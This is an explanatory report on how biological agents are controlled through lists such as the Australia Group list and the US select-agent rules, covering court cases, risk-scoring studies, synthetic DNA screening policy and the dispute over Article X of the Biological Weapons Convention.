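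Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam had altered H5N1 avian influenza virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and wanted to publish the work in the American journal *Science*. The Dutch government held that sending the manuscript abroad was an export of controlled technology under EU law and needed a licence. Fouchier applied for one under protest. The government granted it in April 2012, and the paper came out that June.

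Erasmus went to court over the principle. EU law exempts "basic scientific research" and information already in the public domain, and Erasmus argued that its work qualified. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government. It read both exemptions narrowly because the rules are meant to prevent the spread of weapons, and found that the research had a practical aim and that the manuscript added to what was already public. The Amsterdam appeal court set that judgment aside in July 2015 because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no remaining interest in a ruling, not because it disagreed with the district court.

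The dispute therefore ended without a binding answer. The district court's reading would be hard to apply widely, since much research on listed pathogens has some practical aim and scientists usually send it to foreign journals. The United States is also an AG participant with H5N1 on its control list, but its export rules generally do not apply to unclassified research submitted for open publication. When a group in Wisconsin produced similar H5N1 results at about the same time, a federal biosecurity advisory board reviewed the paper, and export licensing played no real part.

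### Select-agent rules

A laboratory that never sends anything abroad does not need an export licence. In the United States, separate rules cover the domestic possession, use and transfer of dangerous agents, which the law calls select agents.

These rules grew out of a 1995 case in which Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to white supremacist groups, misrepresented who he was to obtain plague bacteria by mail from a commercial culture collection. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud because owning the bacteria was not a crime. Congress responded with a provision in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 that required the health department to list agents that could severely threaten public health and to regulate their transfer.

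The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drew the first select-agent list largely from the AG's, and it took effect in April 1997. Accounts of its size vary between 42 and 46 agents. The regulation has 36 numbered entries, 24 for pathogens and 12 for toxins. One entry covers five South American viruses and another covers three species of *Brucella*, so counting these separately gives 42. The figure of 46 probably comes from also counting the tick-borne encephalitis viruses separately.

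The 1996 law regulated laboratories that shipped or received select agents, but a laboratory that only stored them did not have to tell anyone. Congress closed this gap after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The USA PATRIOT Act of that year made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies, and barred certain people, such as convicted felons, from handling select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then required laboratories to register before possessing, using or transferring select agents, and required security checks on people with access. It also gave the agriculture department a parallel list for threats to animals and plants.

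Under the 2002 law, officials drawing up the health department's list must consider an agent's effect on human health, how contagious it is and how it reaches people, and whether effective drugs and vaccines exist. They may add other criteria, including the needs of children and other vulnerable groups. The named criteria do not include past use in weapons programmes, which is the first of the AG's factors, or the practicality of control. The two departments must review their lists at least every two years, and they publish proposed changes for comment, a process with no equivalent in the AG.

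The 2012 review removed 19 agents, added three viruses and created a higher category, Tier 1. Officials selected 13 agents for Tier 1 based on their capacity to cause mass casualties or economic devastation, their ability to spread between hosts, their low infectious dose, and any history of interest in them as weapons. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must meet stricter physical security rules and assess the suitability of their staff. The AG has no tiers, and its main list treats the smallpox and Newcastle disease viruses alike.

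Enforcement has been modest. By mid-2015, officials had found 30 civil violations in about 13 years and collected some $2.4 million in fines.

### How the two lists compare today

The U.S. select-agent list now has roughly 60 agents, including plant pathogens, which the Australia Group lists separately. The two lists still overlap heavily on human and animal agents.

| Relation | Examples |
|---|---|
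| On both | *Bacillus anthracis*, *Yersinia pestis*, Nipah virus, foot-and-mouth disease virus, ricin |
| AG list only | *Brucella* species, *Vibrio cholerae*, chikungunya virus, Japanese encephalitis virus, aflatoxins |
| US select-agent list only | *Rickettsia rickettsii*, which causes Rocky Mountain spotted fever |
| Narrower in the US | Monkeypox virus (clade I only), Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus (two subtypes excluded), conotoxins (one type only) |
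| Wider in the US | Tick-borne encephalitis virus (Siberian as well as Far Eastern subtype) |

Some of these differences arise because the two sets of rules have different purposes. The United States removed Japanese encephalitis virus from its select-agent list in 2012 and the *Brucella* species more recently, but kept both under export control. A government can trust its own laboratories with an agent and still want to know which foreign ones are buying it. The select-agent rules also exempt small quantities of toxin, while the AG's list has no minimum amount.

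The opposite case, in which a country regulates an agent at home but does not control its export, is harder to justify. The United States has dealt with this by controlling exports of some select agents that are on none of the AG's lists, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted when it revised the entry for *Mycoplasma mycoides*. An American laboratory that sends anthrax bacteria to a country outside the AG needs both a select-agent registration to hold the culture and a licence to export it.

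### Denmark's single list

Denmark uses the AG's list to control both exports and activities within the country. A 2008 law requires companies and laboratories to have a licence to possess, make, use, store, buy, sell or transfer the listed agents in Denmark. The Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness issues the licences and inspects the holders, and each holder must appoint someone responsible for biosecurity. The law also covers related materials that could help someone make or deliver a biological weapon.

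Using one list for domestic and export controls is simpler for laboratories, which do not have to check whether an agent regulated in storage is also regulated for export. But it makes Denmark's domestic rules depend on decisions made for export control. The AG considers how a control would affect the spread of weapons between countries, not whether Danish hospital laboratories store cultures safely. When participants remove an agent because foreign buyers can easily find it in nature, Denmark has to decide whether the same reason justifies ending domestic supervision.

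## Whether naming agents is a sound way to control biological risk

Four staff members at the Danish centre that licenses listed agents and works with the AG's list every day argue that such lists are no longer enough (Hofman-Bang, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026, *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*). They also explain why governments built their controls around lists, and much of that reasoning still holds.

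### What a list does well

A list is easy to apply because a customs officer can compare the name on a shipping form with a published entry, and an exporter can check in advance whether a culture needs a licence. Publication also gives people notice of what is controlled, so a court can more fairly punish someone for ignoring a named entry than for misjudging what counts as dangerous. American prosecutors had no such entry to rely on when Larry Wayne Harris obtained plague bacteria in 1995.

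Lists also restrict things that weapons programmes have needed. Hofman-Bang and colleagues cite two cases that, in their view, illustrate the preventive value of controls on pathogens and specialised equipment. Iraq produced biological agents in bulk but struggled to disperse them reliably. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists but repeatedly failed to obtain virulent strains and use them effectively.

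The lists explain little of why Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo failed, because the AG had no biological controls until about 1990 and American law did not regulate transfers of these agents until 1997. Iraq obtained its agents but had trouble dispersing them, which is a better argument for controlling equipment and know-how than for controlling cultures. Aum Shinrikyo's case better supports a list of pathogens, because it suggests that even a well-funded group can fail because it lacks the right strain.

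American laboratories made 3,412 transfers of select agents between 2004 and 2010, with one confirmed loss in transit and no reported thefts, according to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*. This record is reassuring, but without comparable figures from before the select agent rules, nobody can say how many thefts the rules prevented.

### Past programmes and new threats

Critics object that lists reflect the weapons programmes of the last century. Hofman-Bang and colleagues note that the AG has considered an agent's history in such programmes important, and the first of its Factors for Consideration is past pursuit of the agent as a weapon.

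Wells, Grisham and Parker (2025), in *Trimming tiers*, looked for the same tendency in the American select-agent list. They reviewed the literature on every agent and compared the 15 in Tier 1 with the rest. For yes-or-no traits, they divided the odds that a Tier 1 agent has the trait by the odds for other agents, and treated an odds ratio of 3 or more as a marked difference.

| Trait | Tier 1 | Other select agents | Odds ratio |
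|---|---|---|---|
| Past weapons work, including attempts | 80.0% | 52.1% | 3.68 |
| Vaccine developed | 73.3% | 37.5% | 4.58 |
| Treatment developed | 73.3% | 12.5% | 19.25 |
| Spreads between hosts | 53.3% | 56.2% | 0.89 |

Tier 1 agents were also deadlier, with an average untreated mortality of 48.4%, compared with 24.0% for the other agents. But the two groups did not differ in their ability to spread between hosts, and Tier 1 agents were far more likely to have a vaccine or treatment. Wells and colleagues suggest that governments spent more on countermeasures for the agents they feared most, but did not relax the rules once these became available. Officials have changed Tier 1 only twice since 2012, both times to add an agent.

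The odds ratio makes the evidence on past weapons work look stronger than it is. Wells and colleagues describe Tier 1 agents as 3.68 times more likely to have a history of weapons work, but that is a ratio of odds, and the percentages differ by a factor of only about 1.5. Fifteen agents is a small group, and public records of weapons programmes are patchy and often anecdotal. The study also did not examine the AG's list. Agents have proved easier to remove from that list than from Tier 1, as the removals of dengue virus and cholera toxin show.

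#### How far the AG's other controls reach

The usual reply to this objection is that the Australia Group controls genetic elements as well as named agents. The clause on genetic elements works well when someone uses genetic material from a listed agent, but it does not cover natural mutations in unlisted organisms or designed agents that contain no genes from a listed one.

Catch-all controls can cover any item, including a newly discovered organism. They depend on information about the buyer, so they are much more useful against a procurement network that intelligence agencies already know about than against a new customer with plausible paperwork.

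Equipment controls may be the best protection against unknown agents, since a controlled fermenter needs a licence whatever the buyer plans to grow in it. But they become less effective as technology spreads. Hofman-Bang and colleagues argue that restrictions on physical goods get easier to avoid as alternative methods multiply, and that broad restrictions would burden ordinary biotechnology. The AG also adds equipment slowly, as it did with peptide synthesizers.

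The list still covers some products of synthetic biology. Scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 and the much larger horsepox virus in 2017. If someone rebuilt a listed virus this way, the March 2026 wording would clearly cover it. But export licensing applies only when something crosses a border, and laboratories often buy synthetic DNA from suppliers in their own country.

The AG has said little in public about how artificial intelligence might change these risks. In the chair's statement on the June 2026 plenary, it reported that participants had discussed AI among other emerging technologies and "noted both its benefits and risks", but it did not connect AI with any change to the list.

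### Scoring agents by risk

A list could depend less on history if officials scored each agent for the danger it poses now. In *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* (2022), Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues tried this with 73 pathogens, including current and former select agents and some never designated as such. They scored each from 0 to 10 on 15 criteria, such as severity of illness and availability of treatment. They weighted and added the scores, and plotted the difficulty of an attack against its likely consequences.

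Much of the data the team needed did not exist. The largest gaps were in survival in air and the dose that infects a person, so the team often used figures from related organisms or animal studies. Six of the pathogens had fewer than ten known human cases. Even plentiful data could be misleading. The reported fatality rate for Rift Valley fever is 11–45%, but the team used a figure below 1% because most infections are mild or cause no symptoms.

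The unweighted scores broadly matched the official categories. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible agent, most Tier 1 agents scored 0.64–0.77, most other select agents 0.45–0.70 and unregulated pathogens 0.09–0.56. Because these ranges overlap, any cut-off would contradict some existing classifications, and Pillai and colleagues found no natural threshold in the scores.

The team then varied the weights across thousands of scenarios, and most agents stayed on the same side of the cutoff. A separate method, which ruled out any pathogen that fell short on a single key criterion, gave similar results. Both methods classified the same eight select agents as not needing that status, and officials had already proposed removing five of them. Scoring can therefore identify entries that should be reviewed, but it cannot by itself determine where the cutoff should be.

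Many pathogens on the AG's list did not reach the high-risk region in any scenario, including *Vibrio cholerae*, three *Brucella* species and the chikungunya, Japanese encephalitis and yellow fever viruses. These results do not justify removing them from the list, because the study covered only attacks on people through air or food and, where possible, used fatality rates from countries with good health care. Cholera is much more dangerous where treatment is scarce. The study also left out the financial cost of regulation and did not examine whether export controls would slow the spread of weapons.

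Lists made for different purposes often rank the same agent differently. Tian and Zheng (2014), in *Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists*, found that the US National Institutes of Health placed anthrax bacteria in the second of four risk groups for laboratory safety, while American, European and Russian biodefence lists all put them in the top category. Both rankings are reasonable, because anthrax rarely spreads from a laboratory worker to other people but has a long history as a weapon.

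The scores also weaken one popular argument against lists. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) cites Zika virus, which emerged with little warning from experts, as the kind of threat that a short list leaves out. But Zika never scored in the high-risk region either, so although it exposed a serious gap in disease surveillance, it is a poor example of a potential weapon that a list missed.

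### Dangerous functions instead of species names

A deeper objection is that species names are the wrong unit of control, because dangerous species have many harmless genes and harmless species can acquire dangerous ones. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) repeats an earlier criticism that pathogen lists are "both too specific and too ambiguous" for many of their uses. Rather than relying solely on lists of regulated agents, the US health department's guidance for DNA suppliers (HHS, 2023) called for also assessing sequences of concern, meaning genetic sequences that could contribute to disease or harm, whether or not they come from a listed agent.

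This is sound biology but difficult to turn into a rule. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, reports that no central database of such sequences exists and that building a secure one would be technically hard. The threshold for a match is also unsettled. A stricter screen catches more dangerous sequences but also flags more harmless orders, which someone then has to review. Scientists often cannot tell what a sequence does by reading it, a problem that the National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) examined at length.

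Controls based on function would still need lists. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* (2023) recommends that governments draw up an official list of sequences of concern, but does not specify how they should select and maintain its entries. Deciding which sequences to include would raise the same arguments as deciding which organisms to include in the AG's list.

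The AG already applies a functional test to bacterial and fungal genes. That test leaves harmless genes uncontrolled, but it gives exporters less clear notice of what is controlled than names do. It seems reasonable to control whole organisms by species name and their genes by a functional test.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Control lists also affect the sale of synthetic DNA. In synthesis screening, a supplier compares each order with sequences from regulated agents, and if it finds a match, it checks that the customer has a legitimate use. The 2024 American screening framework defined a sequence of concern as one that best matched an agent on the select-agent list or the Commerce Control List, unless an unregulated organism also had it. Since the Commerce Control List contains the AG's entries, a decision by the AG could eventually change what an American supplier looked for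 in a domestic order.

The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), an analysis by NTI, a non-profit security organisation. The suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a laboratory, must not run any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. Researchers can lose their funding for violations and become ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

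The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will test the screening systems and maintain the list of sequences of concern. NIST could continue to follow the AG's entries closely or go well beyond them.

Drew Endy of Stanford University called the US move from voluntary to verified screening of synthetic DNA real progress but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work, according to 王's report in a Chinese science newspaper, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026). More importantly, the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to them, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

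Europe's rules are less developed. Berman (April 2026) counts Britain among the few countries with government screening guidance, but finds that most countries have no explicit requirement. The European Commission has included screening in biotechnology legislation, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American purchasing rules to encourage screening abroad, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

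AI tools can now design proteins that may work like a known toxin but have a very different sequence, so screening only for matches to known sequences may miss some of them. Hofman-Bang and colleagues propose screening with AI that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence does, but warn that such a tool could also be misused.

### The cost to research

Listing an agent can also discourage the research that protects people from it. In 2010 the microbiologists Casadevall and Relman, in *Microbial threat lists*, accepted that the select-agent rules restricted access and helped prosecutors. But they argued that lists based on species names could hold back work on vaccines and treatments, leaving society more vulnerable to attacks and epidemics. They also suggested that some laboratories had destroyed their microbe collections to avoid registering them. They thought the security gain was clearest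 for agents that no longer circulate in nature, such as smallpox virus.

Morse replied that much of the evidence for harm was anecdotal. He was not a neutral judge, because he had co-chaired the committee that designed the original American rules, but he reported evidence on both sides. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of select-agent researchers said the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators still agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

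The most informative figures come from Dias and colleagues, whose study Morse discusses. They counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after the 2002 law, and used an unregulated bacterium as a control.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| *Bacillus anthracis* | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 |

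Productivity fell for all three, but by much more for the regulated agents. The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola still rose, because funding grew faster than productivity fell. The rapid growth in funding and a shift to expensive animal studies in high-containment laboratories probably explain some of the fall in productivity. The rules may well have raised costs, but these figures cannot show by how much.

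They show even less about export controls. Dias and colleagues did not ask whether export licences were a significant obstacle, although researchers told them that restrictions on transfers had slowed work with foreign partners. A select-agent laboratory must follow security rules every day, while export licensing matters only when something is shipped abroad. The AG's list therefore probably imposes a smaller burden, which falls mostly on international collaborations and on laboratories that depend on foreign samples.

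### The dispute over Article X

Those laboratories are often in countries outside the AG, so the argument about cost is also political. The Non-Aligned Movement objects that the AG, to which its members do not belong, decides which exports to them need a licence. It bases this objection on Article X of the BWC, which promises technical exchange for peaceful purposes and says that parties should carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development.

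The AG answers that controls make trade possible. In its June 2026 statement, it argued that effective national controls provide the "confidence, trust and assurance" that exporters of sensitive goods need. Participants also backed work within the BWC on a new mechanism for international cooperation and assistance, and repeated their offer to help any state meet its obligations under the treaty.

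The Biological Weapons Convention supports both sides. Article III forbids parties to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and a government can hardly comply without checking what its laboratories export. The Australia Group's guidelines also let participants refuse exports only on fairly narrow grounds, and Australia, a participant, has issued a permit for inactivated viruses that allows shipments to China, Pakistan and Syria.

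The complaint that the system discriminates against non-members is harder to dismiss. Since December 2023 the United States has allowed most listed agents to be exported to Australia Group members without a licence, while a laboratory in a non-member country with equally good controls must still wait for one. That country cannot remove the disadvantage just by improving its laws, because any single participant can block it from joining.

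It is unclear how much peaceful research the controls prevent, because participants do not appear to publish how often they refuse to export pathogens to laboratories outside the group. They already track refusals for their no-undercut policy, so they could release annual totals by region without naming buyers.
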